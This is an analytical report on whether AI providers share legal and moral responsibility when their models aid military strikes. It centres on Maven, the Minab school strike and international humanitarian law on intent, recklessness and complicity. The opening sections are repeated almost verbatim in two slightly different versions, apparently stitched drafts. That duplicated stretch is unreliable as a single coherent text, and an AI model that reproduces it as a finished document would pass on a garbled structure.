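# When a General-Purpose AI Provider Becomes Complicit in Lethal Military Operations

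## How general-purpose AI models come to be used in military strikes

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on a very large and varied dataset so that it can translate, summarise, write computer code and answer questions about a document or an image. The best known are large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People mostly use them for office work and study, but armed forces use them too. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) uses Claude.

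A company that trains a general-purpose AI model and supplies it to others (a provider) can contribute through that model to the decision to fire a missile, even though it neither approves the target nor fires the missile itself. If the missile kills people unlawfully, this contribution raises the question of whether the provider is complicit, meaning responsible for helping another party commit a wrong rather than for committing it. How serious that question is depends a good deal on what the model was doing and how the armed force obtained it.

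### From intelligence to strike

A planned air strike usually starts with analysts collecting intercepted calls and messages, satellite and drone images, and reports from informants, long before anyone chooses a weapon. They use this material to identify places and people that might be military targets and enter them in a database. Planners rank the candidates, compare them with lists of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, match each one with a weapon and a time, and draft a plan for a commander to approve. After the strike, analysts compare new images with old ones to judge the damage and decide whether to strike again.

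A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or checks possible targets or plans for a human who decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Palantir is an integrator here, a contractor that builds a provider's model into a military system.

Much of this software is older than today's language models. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine vision to drone video. Engineers train a vision system on labelled pictures until it can mark vehicles, launchers or buildings in new ones, and its output is typically a box on an image with a confidence score. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, date the Pentagon's use of machine vision in targeting to 2021, with deployments in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and call language models relative latecomers. (Sarah Shoker once led OpenAI's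 geopolitics team; Jessica Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht.)

A language model mostly works on text. Suppose a vision system has marked a row of vehicles in a walled compound. Speech-recognition software transcribes an intercepted phone call, and a language model translates the transcript and summarizes it with forty other calls in one paragraph. A planner then asks the model for every site linked to a certain naval unit. The model searches the reports and ranks the compound and a dozen other sites, with a short reason for each. It can then draft the strike plan and, after the strike, write the damage report from analysts' notes.

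The division of labour is less clear than this suggests. Newer general-purpose models process images as well as text. A ranking on an operator's screen may come from an ordinary scoring formula, with the language model used only to request it, and outsiders can seldom tell which system produced the ranking. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in the war in Iran, which goes well beyond translation.

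The kind of software also affects how easily people notice its mistakes. If image-recognition software draws a box around the wrong building, anyone who looks at the image can see the error. But a reader cannot tell from a language model's fluent summary that it left out the one report describing the building as a school.

### Three rules for any attack

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack. Three of its rules matter for the rest of this report.

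- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A naval barracks is a lawful target, and the school next door is not, unless an armed force has turned it to military use.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Flattening an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked truck would break this rule.
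- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military and to spare civilians. That can mean checking a ten-year-old file entry against a recent satellite photograph, or striking at an hour when a nearby school is empty.

The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a Geneva-based organisation of judges and lawyers, invoked all three rules after the strike on a school in Minab, described below. Human Rights Watch (2026) focused on the third, arguing that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions in the strike.

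Decision-support systems bear most directly on precautions, because verification is part of the work they speed up. Shoker and Dorsey argue that where technology makes extra precautions feasible, it can raise the standard the attacker has to meet. One could argue instead that a commander with a thousand targets to approve in a day can feasibly do less checking on each. Shoker and Dorsey's reading of "feasible" seems right to me, at least where the attacker chose the pace.

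## How general-purpose AI models come to be used in military strikes

Developers train a general-purpose AI model on large and varied data, so that a single model can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions about documents and images. The best known are large language models such as Claude from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Grok from xAI. People mostly use them for office work and study, but armed forces also use them. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) uses Claude.

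A provider is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model and supplies it to others. Its model can contribute to a decision to fire a missile, even though the provider neither fires missiles nor approves targets. If the missile kills people unlawfully, this raises the question of whether the provider is complicit, meaning responsible for helping with another's wrong rather than for committing it. How serious that question is depends a good deal on what the model was doing and how the armed force obtained it.

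### From intelligence to strike

A planned air strike usually starts with analysts collecting intercepted calls and messages, satellite and drone images, and reports from informants. They use this material to identify places and people that might be military targets, and enter them in a database. Planners rank the candidates, compare them with lists of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, match each one with a weapon and a time, and draft a plan for a commander to approve. After the strike, analysts compare new images with old ones to judge the damage and decide whether to strike again.

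A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or checks possible targets or plans for a human who then decides. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Palantir is the integrator, the contractor that builds a provider's model into a military system.

Much of this software is older than today's language models. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine vision to drone video. Engineers train a vision system on labelled pictures until it can mark vehicles, launchers or buildings in new ones, and its output is typically a box on an image with a confidence score. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, date the Pentagon's use of machine vision in targeting to 2021, mention its use in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and call language models relative latecomers. (Sarah Shoker once led OpenAI's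 geopolitics team; Jessica Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht.)

A language model mostly works on text. Suppose a vision system has marked a row of vehicles in a walled compound. Speech-recognition software transcribes an intercepted phone call, and a language model translates it and summarizes it with forty other calls in one paragraph. A planner asks for every site linked to a certain naval unit. The model searches the reports, returns the compound and a dozen other places, and ranks them with a short reason for each. It can then draft the strike plan and, after the strike, write the damage report from analysts' notes.

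The division of labour is less clear-cut than this description. Newer general-purpose models process images as well as text. A ranking on an operator's screen may come from an ordinary scoring formula, with the language model used only to request it, and an outsider can seldom tell whether the formula or the model produced the ranking. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in the war in Iran, which goes well beyond translation.

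The kind of software also affects how easily people notice its mistakes. Anyone who looks at the image can see that the software has drawn a box around the wrong building, but someone reading a fluent summary cannot tell from the text that it leaves out the one report describing the building as a school.

### Three rules for any attack

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

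- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A naval barracks is a lawful target, and the school next door is not, unless an armed force has turned it to military use.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Flattening an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked truck would break this rule.
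- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military and to spare civilians. That can mean checking a ten-year-old file entry against a recent satellite photograph, or striking at an hour when a nearby school is empty.

The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a Geneva-based organisation of judges and lawyers, invoked all three after missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Human Rights Watch (2026) focused on precautions, which it said the United States had apparently failed to take there.

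Decision-support systems bear most directly on the duty to take feasible precautions, because verification is among the tasks they speed up. Shoker and Dorsey argue that where technology makes extra precautions feasible, it can raise the standard that the attacker has to meet. On a nearly opposite reading of "feasible", a commander with a thousand targets to approve in a day can do less checking on each. Shoker and Dorsey's reading is more plausible, at least where the attacker chose the pace.

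### Five forms of supply

Armed forces get AI models by several routes. The route largely determines the provider's visibility, meaning its ability to see how its model is used after delivery, and how much the provider can change or stop. Five routes account for most cases, and this report refers to them by letter.

- (A) Downloadable weights that an army runs itself. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model on their own computers. Once the provider has published them it sees nothing of their use and cannot switch them off. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms forbade military use.
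- (B) An ordinary commercial account. A military unit pays for access on the terms open to any customer, from the provider or from a cloud company that resells the model. The model runs on the seller's servers, so the seller can keep some record of use and can suspend the account. With a reseller in between, the provider may have neither power.
- (C) A standard model inside an integrator's system on a classified network. The integrator connects the provider's usual model to military data and to the operators' screens. The provider knows broadly what the system is for, but its staff generally cannot watch individual uses. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks.
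- (D) A version customised for national-security users. The provider adjusts the model itself, for instance so that it refuses less often when a user gives it classified material. Anthropic announced such a version, Claude Gov, in June 2025.
- (E) The provider's own engineers tuning a targeting workflow. They write the instructions, connect the databases, adjust the ranking and test the results with operators, so they know the task in detail. The nearest publicly reported case concerns a cloud company: the Guardian reported in January 2025 that Israel's defence ministry had bought some 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft. What those hours went into is only partly public.

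In practice, a model can be supplied in more than one of these forms at once. According to US court filings from June 2026, a government version of Grok ran inside Maven during operations against Iran, making it a customised model (D) supplied through an integrator (C).

### Claude, Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Shoker and Dorsey put the total for the first 38 days above 13,000. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

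*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude was part of the Pentagon's Maven platform. In September the Pentagon, by then in a contract dispute with Anthropic, said it had stopped using the company's products and removed them from Maven. Claude's presence in the platform does not show that it contributed to any particular strike. Maven also included Grok, which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited with supporting attacks on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

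On the first morning of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two death tolls. The town's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and some early press reports gave at least 175.

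The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside it, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The administration had still not directly accepted blame when the Associated Press (2026) published its reconstruction in July.

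The reason the school was targeted is less certain, though most accounts point to old data. The building was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. It was inside the compound's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. Within two weeks, the New York Times reported that the US inquiry would probably blame outdated targeting information, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Even insiders seemed unsure at that stage. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post (2026) of "some confusion on why it was on the target list", and another did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for a nearby arms depot.

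In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the software's role, citing people involved in the unreleased inquiry. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack.

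An analyst had noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Erfan (2026) relays this detail from Bloomberg in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than the findings it reports. According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir nevertheless added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

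An earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), attributes the view in its title to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. It conflicts with Bloomberg's account less than the headlines suggest. In Bloomberg's account, people let a record go out of date, failed to pass on the correction, and then relied on a list that software had compiled from the record. Whether to call that a human error or an AI error is partly a matter of emphasis.

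None of these accounts shows what, if anything, a language model did, which is the more important gap for a provider. Claude, Grok or an ordinary database query could have put the school on the list. Amodei has said he does not know whether Claude was involved, and Amnesty International USA complained that the public still had no further information about AI's possible role in the decision.

The inquiry that might settle this remains unpublished. KEYT reported in July that, according to members of Congress, the officer in charge, a general from outside Central Command, had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covers the October news that senior officials meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that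 the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.

In September the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in the Minab strike. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or spill-over from an attack on the base, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The finding is not binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. The lawyer Gabor Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

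### The Venezuela operation

Much less is known about Venezuela. US forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and in February Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. The Wall Street Journal traced that use to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which would make this a case of supply through an integrator (C). The model's task has not been made public. It might have summarised Spanish-language intercepts or helped to plan the raid, which would be very different kinds of help. In his statement later that month, Amodei does not mention Venezuela, but he writes that Anthropic has never objected to particular military operations.

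### OpenAI models and the war in Gaza

The Israeli military obtained OpenAI's models indirectly, through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. This is close to an ordinary commercial account (B), but on a large scale and through a reseller. In February 2025, an Associated Press investigation drawing on internal company information found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week of the 7 October 2023 Hamas attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

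These figures show the military's dependence on AI more clearly than its use of AI in targeting. The investigation did not give the starting amount for the 200-fold rise, which combines two companies' products. The link to strikes comes from an Israeli intelligence officer, who said that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages and could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. The officer had also seen errors in machine translation. An Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher also means "payment", and one mistranslation could have put people who were only discussing payments on a target list. He did not trace that error to an OpenAI model.

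The most notorious numbers from Gaza, a list of 37,000 potential targets and about 20 seconds to approve each one, concern a system that the Israeli military built itself. Shoker and Dorsey rightly cite them as evidence that decision support can weaken human review, but the numbers are not evidence about OpenAI.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military. Microsoft said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. That September, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry.

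### The question for providers

Anthropic knew that its model was in a targeting platform but cannot say whether the model was involved in the Minab strike. OpenAI's models reached an army with which OpenAI says it had no partnership. Neither company chose a target, but both made a product that armed forces found useful in war. If such a strike was unlawful, what must the provider have done and known to share responsibility for the deaths?

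## The wrong that a provider could be complicit in

Complicity is derivative, meaning that a helper shares responsibility for a wrong that another person or state commits. Without that principal wrong, the helper cannot be complicit. Suppose a language model finds a naval barracks in thousands of intelligence reports, and a commander checks the file and orders a strike that kills forty sailors. Humanitarian law allows attacks on a barracks, so the provider has not helped anyone break that law, even if the commander would never have found the barracks without the model and the provider knew exactly what the model was for.

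To convict an accomplice, a court needs proof that someone committed the principal wrong, but that person need not have been convicted. They may be dead, have fled or never have been identified. The Pentagon's delay in publishing its Minab inquiry would therefore not clear a provider.

There are four candidates for the principal wrong.

- A war crime, which an individual commits with a guilty mind. A commander who orders a strike on a clinic that he knows is treating patients commits one.
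- A state's breach of humanitarian law, which can occur even if no individual is a criminal. An air force that bombs a clinic because nobody updated a map may commit one.
- An unlawful resort to force. A state can start a war it had no right to start and then attack nothing but barracks.
- A lawful but unjust killing, which is a wrong in morals only. A conscript who dies at his post defending his country against an invader may be a lawful target, and his death may still be an injustice.

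### What the attacker must intend

The *Rome Statute* (1998), the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines three war crimes that matter most for air strikes. Article 8(2)(b)(i) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, and Article 8(2)(b)(ii) does the same for civilian objects such as schools. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers launching an attack while knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage expected. The ordinary rule of proportionality omits the word "clearly", so an attack can break that rule without being a crime.

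Article 30 requires intent and knowledge by default. An attacker intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. He knows a fact if he is aware of it. So he commits the crime of attacking civilians or a civilian building only if he is aware that the target is civilian.

This is why an honest mistake of fact normally excludes guilt. An officer who believes that a school is a barracks intends to hit the building but not to attack civilians. If he also believes it holds only sailors, he does not know that any civilian will die, let alone too many. Under Article 32, such a mistake excludes guilt whenever it removes the required state of mind, even if the mistake is unreasonable. At trial, however, judges may not believe that the officer made a very unreasonable mistake.

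Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, applies this standard to an error caused by old database entries and concludes that such an error "falls well short" of the crime if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. Boothby (2026) likewise says in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but was a war crime only if the attackers had the required knowledge.

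Failing to check is not a separate crime under the statute. Rona (2026), who worked on the document that spells out the elements of each crime, recalls in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters deliberately left out failure to take precautions because they thought the standard was too vague to be a basis for punishment.

### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless attacker knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason, while a negligent one fails to notice such a risk when he should have. A planner who suspects that a file is out of date but approves the strike without checking is reckless. If the file's age never occurs to him, he is negligent.

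The main authority for punishing recklessness is *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the general whose troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo for almost two years. The judges held that an attack on civilians must be wilful to be a crime, and that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber later confirmed this in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces.

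*Galić* is a less useful precedent for Minab than it first appears, because the judges also required the prosecution to show that the attacker was aware of the victims' civilian status. If that status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person in the circumstances could have believed the target was a combatant. A commander with a reasonable but false belief would be acquitted under both *Galić* and the Rome Statute. The two standards differ for a commander who has real doubts, ignores them and hits a target that no reasonable person would have thought military.

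In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) argues for the wider standard. She cites the Red Cross's study of customary law, which treats reckless attacks as wilful, and the jurist Antonio Cassese, who in 1999 gave the example of someone shelling a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians. More than 100 US-based experts on international law took a similar position on 2 April 2026, saying that the Minab strike probably violated humanitarian law and could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, acknowledges that scholars disagree and that the US military generally reads "wilfully" as deliberately.

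Much of the disagreement comes from the different wording each court applies. The Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted the word "wilfully" in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians. The ICC must apply "intentionally" together with Article 30 of its statute, which its judges have read as excluding recklessness. A reckless attack can therefore be a war crime under customary law without meeting the ICC's test for intent.

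The answer at Minab would depend on what each person knew. According to Erfan, relaying Bloomberg, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Anyone who sincerely expected that was at worst careless, because they thought the software had dealt with the risk. An official who knew that the files were old and that hardly anyone was left to check them could be more than careless. According to the same account, Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Kumar treats such cuts as possible evidence of recklessness at the top, and Rona thinks those who set the policies are more exposed to prosecution than those who carried out the strike.

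The timing of the missiles could also matter. Just Security describes three hits in quick succession (other accounts describe two) and reports that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first hit, and that the second missile struck that room. If anyone directing the attack learned between hits that children were inside and then fired again, they did so knowing children were there, not just risking it. This would not apply if all the missiles were already in flight, because nobody could then have made a new decision.

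The war crime for which the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds was launching "an indiscriminate attack", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, published by the anti-war outlet Antiwar.com. Anzalone also writes that the mission concluded US forces targeted the school building intentionally. This could mislead, because the attackers could have aimed at the building intentionally while believing it was something else. Rona, writing months before the mission reported, noted that lawyers usually reserve the charge of indiscriminate attack for an attacker who does not care what he hits.

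### A state's breach with no guilty individual

A state is responsible when its conduct, including that of its armed forces, breaches one of its international obligations. A guilty mind matters only if the particular obligation requires one. The duty to take precautions does not, so failing to do what was feasible is enough to breach it. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol sets out this duty. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the rule as customary law.

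The evidence on this point is much stronger than the evidence of a crime. The school was a fixed site, and Just Security notes that its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Kumar adds that Reuters found years of public online activity about the school. Both find it hard to reconcile the use of such an old record with the duty to verify. Human Rights Watch's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

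The United States could answer that, under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, commanders must act in good faith on the information available to them, and poor military judgment does not in itself violate the duty to take precautions. This defence is stronger for a commander who had to decide at once than for a planning staff with a fixed target beside a base. It also leaves open whether the staff should have obtained better information.

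Lawyers disagree more about the principle of distinction. Just Security considers an attack on an actual school to be, on its face, a breach of that principle, while Rona doubts that a good-faith mistake breaches it. The United States could be responsible either way, because the failure to verify the target is a separate breach.

When knowledge is scattered across an organisation, a state can be at fault even if no individual is criminally guilty. If Bloomberg's account of the analyst's unshared 2019 note is right, the US military as a whole had the correct information about Minab, but perhaps no one who had it took part in the decision. A criminal court judges each person on what they knew, whereas state responsibility covers the whole chain, including the failure to connect the two databases.

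The US military has distinguished violations of the law of armed conflict from war crimes. After its aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, it investigated and found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It declined to call this a war crime because, as Kumar quotes it, the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". A state responsible for such violations owes full reparation, including compensation, even if they are not war crimes.

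A principal wrong may exist even if no soldier ever stands trial. Whether a company can be legally complicit in a state's breach is a separate question. The best-known rule on helping a state to break international law, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, applies only when the helper is another state.

### An unlawful resort to force

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Whether a war is lawful is a separate question from whether its individual strikes are. A missile strike that hits a barracks and harms no civilians may comply with every rule of humanitarian law even if the attacker had no right to start the war.

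Starting such a war can also be the crime of aggression, but only for leaders. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute limits the crime to a person "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action, and Article 25 applies the same limit to accomplices. The chief executive of an AI company does not command an army or decide on war, and so could not be a perpetrator of aggression or an accomplice to it under the statute.

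The American tribunals that sat at Nuremberg after the main trial had already been reluctant to convict suppliers of aggression. In April 1948 judges acquitted Alfried Krupp and eleven colleagues from his steel and arms firm of the aggression charges before the defence had to answer them. That July another tribunal acquitted all the defendants from the chemical company IG Farben of similar charges. Both firms had been central to German rearmament. The Farben judges regarded the defendants as followers rather than leaders, and found no proof that they had known of Hitler's plans for aggressive war. Although the tribunals did not hold the Krupp and Farben defendants responsible for the war itself, they convicted many of them of plundering occupied countries or using slave labour.

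In theory, the Nuremberg-era test covered more people than today's. One of the tribunals asked whether a defendant could "shape or influence" policy, a standard that a powerful industrialist could meet. The current test, in Article 8 bis, requires control or direction.

The war against Iran is the obvious test case. In its letter of 10 March 2026 to the Security Council, the US government claimed to be acting in its own self-defense and in collective self-defense of Israel, and described the campaign as part of an ongoing armed conflict with Iran. Israel also regards the fighting as a continuation of an existing conflict, and therefore as needing no new justification. Secretary of State Marco Rubio separately argued that the United States had to strike first because Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. He later retracted this argument.

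D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, finds none of this sufficient. She accepts that Iran posed a real and lasting threat to both countries, but anticipatory self-defence requires an imminent attack, and neither government had produced evidence of one when she wrote at the end of March. The United States and Iran were not fighting each other immediately before 28 February. On Israel's case, she quotes Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who think the ceasefires of 2025 and the damage already done to Iran's nuclear programme made a new operation harder to justify. Against Rubio's argument, she cites Eliav Lieblich's objection that a state cannot claim self-defence against retaliation for an attack in which it is involved.

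The UN fact-finding mission also found that both the American and Israeli attacks and Iran's retaliatory strikes across the region were contrary to the Charter (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 4 March 2026). No court has ruled on the campaign's legality, and new intelligence could change this assessment, but on the public evidence the case against its legality is clearly stronger.

If that is right, every strike in the campaign served an unlawful war, including strikes on real military targets. This matters for a provider's moral position because its model may have helped with thousands of attacks that complied with humanitarian law. Humanitarian law gives soldiers on both sides the same legal permission to kill, whoever started the war, but many philosophers deny that someone fighting an unjust war has a matching moral permission.

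### Is targeting too fast for human review unlawful in itself?

In June 2026 five organisations (the Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, SOMO and Tech Justice Law) filed an amicus brief, a submission by outsiders to a lawsuit, in Anthropic's case against the Department of War, in support of neither side. Four of them had filed an earlier version in March, according to the Abolitionist Law Center. Their argument would apply to a whole way of fighting, not just to one strike like Minab. As given in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), it is roughly as follows.

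1. Humanitarian law requires humans to judge, case by case, whether a target is lawful and what an attack will do to civilians.
2. Nobody can make that judgment without time to examine what lies behind a recommendation, which may be terabytes of data.
3. The Pentagon uses Claude within Maven in such a way that operators have "mere seconds" to evaluate targets.
4. The operators therefore cannot make the required judgment, and each such use of Claude is unlawful even though a human gives the final approval.
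5. Attacks on civilians that come out of this process are war crimes, and permissive usage policies could be evidence that Anthropic is complicit in them.

The requirement of human judgment is sound, since the duty to verify falls on the people who plan and decide attacks. The claim about time is weaker, because the final approval is only part of the review. Analysts may have watched a bunker for a month before a commander approves the strike in twenty seconds. The test should be whether someone checked the target at some stage and whether the result reached the commander.

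The evidence for "mere seconds" is also weaker for Iran than for Gaza. The brief's specific accounts of soldiers spending seconds on a target come from Israel's campaign in Gaza. For Iran, the brief relies largely on a Guardian report about bombing "quicker than the speed of thought". Bloomberg later reported that work on target lists took minutes, which may or may not have left only seconds for each target.

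The main reply to the brief is that no rule of humanitarian law prohibits speed as such or sets a minimum time for review. Attackers must do what is feasible, and Just Security lists "the time available" as a factor in feasibility. A crew that sees a launcher preparing to fire may have only seconds to decide, and can lawfully act in that time. Faster software might even leave more time for checking. An article in Lawfare makes a related point about Minab, blaming the Pentagon's process for choosing targets rather than its use of AI.

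The organisations anticipate part of this reply, arguing that proper checks would probably use up most of the time that AI saves, so an armed force gains speed only by skipping them. This goes too far as a general claim, because a model can save hours of translation without reducing the time spent on verification. The argument is much more persuasive for a list of fixed sites at the start of a war, because the attacker chose the date and could have allowed more time. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person almost always agrees with the machine, and the brief cites a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations although they could have checked them.

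The step from haste to war crimes is the least secure. If failing to verify is not a crime under the Rome Statute, verifying too quickly is not one either, unless the people who set the pace had the required state of mind. Haste may still be criminal under American law. The US War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings in a bombardment, and Rona argues that this makes a careless attack on a school criminal. The brief relies on the same rule and lists schools among the protected buildings, but the 1907 text does not mention them. Rona acknowledges this and has to classify schools as places devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Just Security reads the American statute more narrowly, as a law against intentional harm.

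An attacker may also hurriedly approve a strike on what turns out to be a real missile depot. The attacker may then have broken the duty to verify, but everyone killed was a lawful target, so a provider could at most have helped with careless procedure. The brief's argument therefore does not show that every death in a fast campaign is unlawful, and anyone who accuses a provider still has to identify attacks in which haste led to unlawful harm.

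### Helping, taking part and failing to prevent

Complicity lies between two other forms of responsibility. The first is joint commission, in which people carry out a common plan and each plays an essential part. Suppose an engineer and a commander agree to kill the inhabitants of a village, and the engineer sets the targeting system to rank their homes first. The engineer is then a perpetrator. A company that supplies the same system without joining the plan is at most an accomplice, even if it makes large profits from the contract.

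Failing to prevent a crime is wrong only for someone who had a duty to prevent it. Military commanders have that duty towards the troops under their control. An AI company ordinarily has no authority over soldiers. A rival company that learns of unlawful strikes from the news and does nothing is not complicit in them.

However, a provider that answers an army's queries every day is more than a bystander, because it gives new help each day and may do so with knowledge it lacked when it signed the contract. A company that published its model's weights two years ago is in a different position, because it has no service left to withdraw.

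Whether a helper is complicit can also depend on the attacker's state of mind. Suppose a provider's engineer knows that a ranking tool drops school labels but says nothing. A commander then honestly mistakes a school for a barracks and attacks it. The commander has committed no war crime, so there is none for the engineer to be complicit in, even though the engineer knew about the defect. A prosecutor would have to argue that the engineer committed the crime himself, using the commander as an unwitting instrument. That requires much more control over the attack, and a much more culpable intent, than an engineer who stays silent about a defect usually has. The state may still have breached its duty to take precautions.

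## How much help counts, and when ordinary supply is enough

A provider is complicit in an unlawful strike only if its help with that strike met the contribution threshold, the minimum amount of help that counts. The usual statement of this threshold comes from *Furundžija* (1998), in which the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) tried a Bosnian Croat commander who kept questioning a prisoner while another soldier raped her. The judges convicted him of aiding and abetting that abuse, which they defined as giving "practical assistance, encouragement, or moral support" that has a substantial effect on the crime. For a software company, the relevant kind of help is practical assistance.

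To prove that help was "substantial," the prosecution must show that it made a significant difference to the crime, but not that the crime would have failed without it. If two dealers each sell a militia enough ammunition for a massacre, each sale has a substantial effect even though the militia needed only one of them.

The judges took this standard from trials held after the Second World War. One trial dealt with the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that carried out mass shootings behind the German front. One defendant, Klingelhoefer, had held several posts, but the court said he would be guilty even if he had only been an interpreter, because he located and evaluated lists of Communist officials and handed them over, knowing that his unit would execute the people named. Another defendant, Ruehl, also knew of the killings, but his rank was too low for him to control or change anything, and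 the court found him not guilty of them.

Klingelhoefer's lists are the closest parallel in the older cases to a model that compiles a target list. His work was clerical and other men did the shooting, but he passed on the names, which led directly to the executions.

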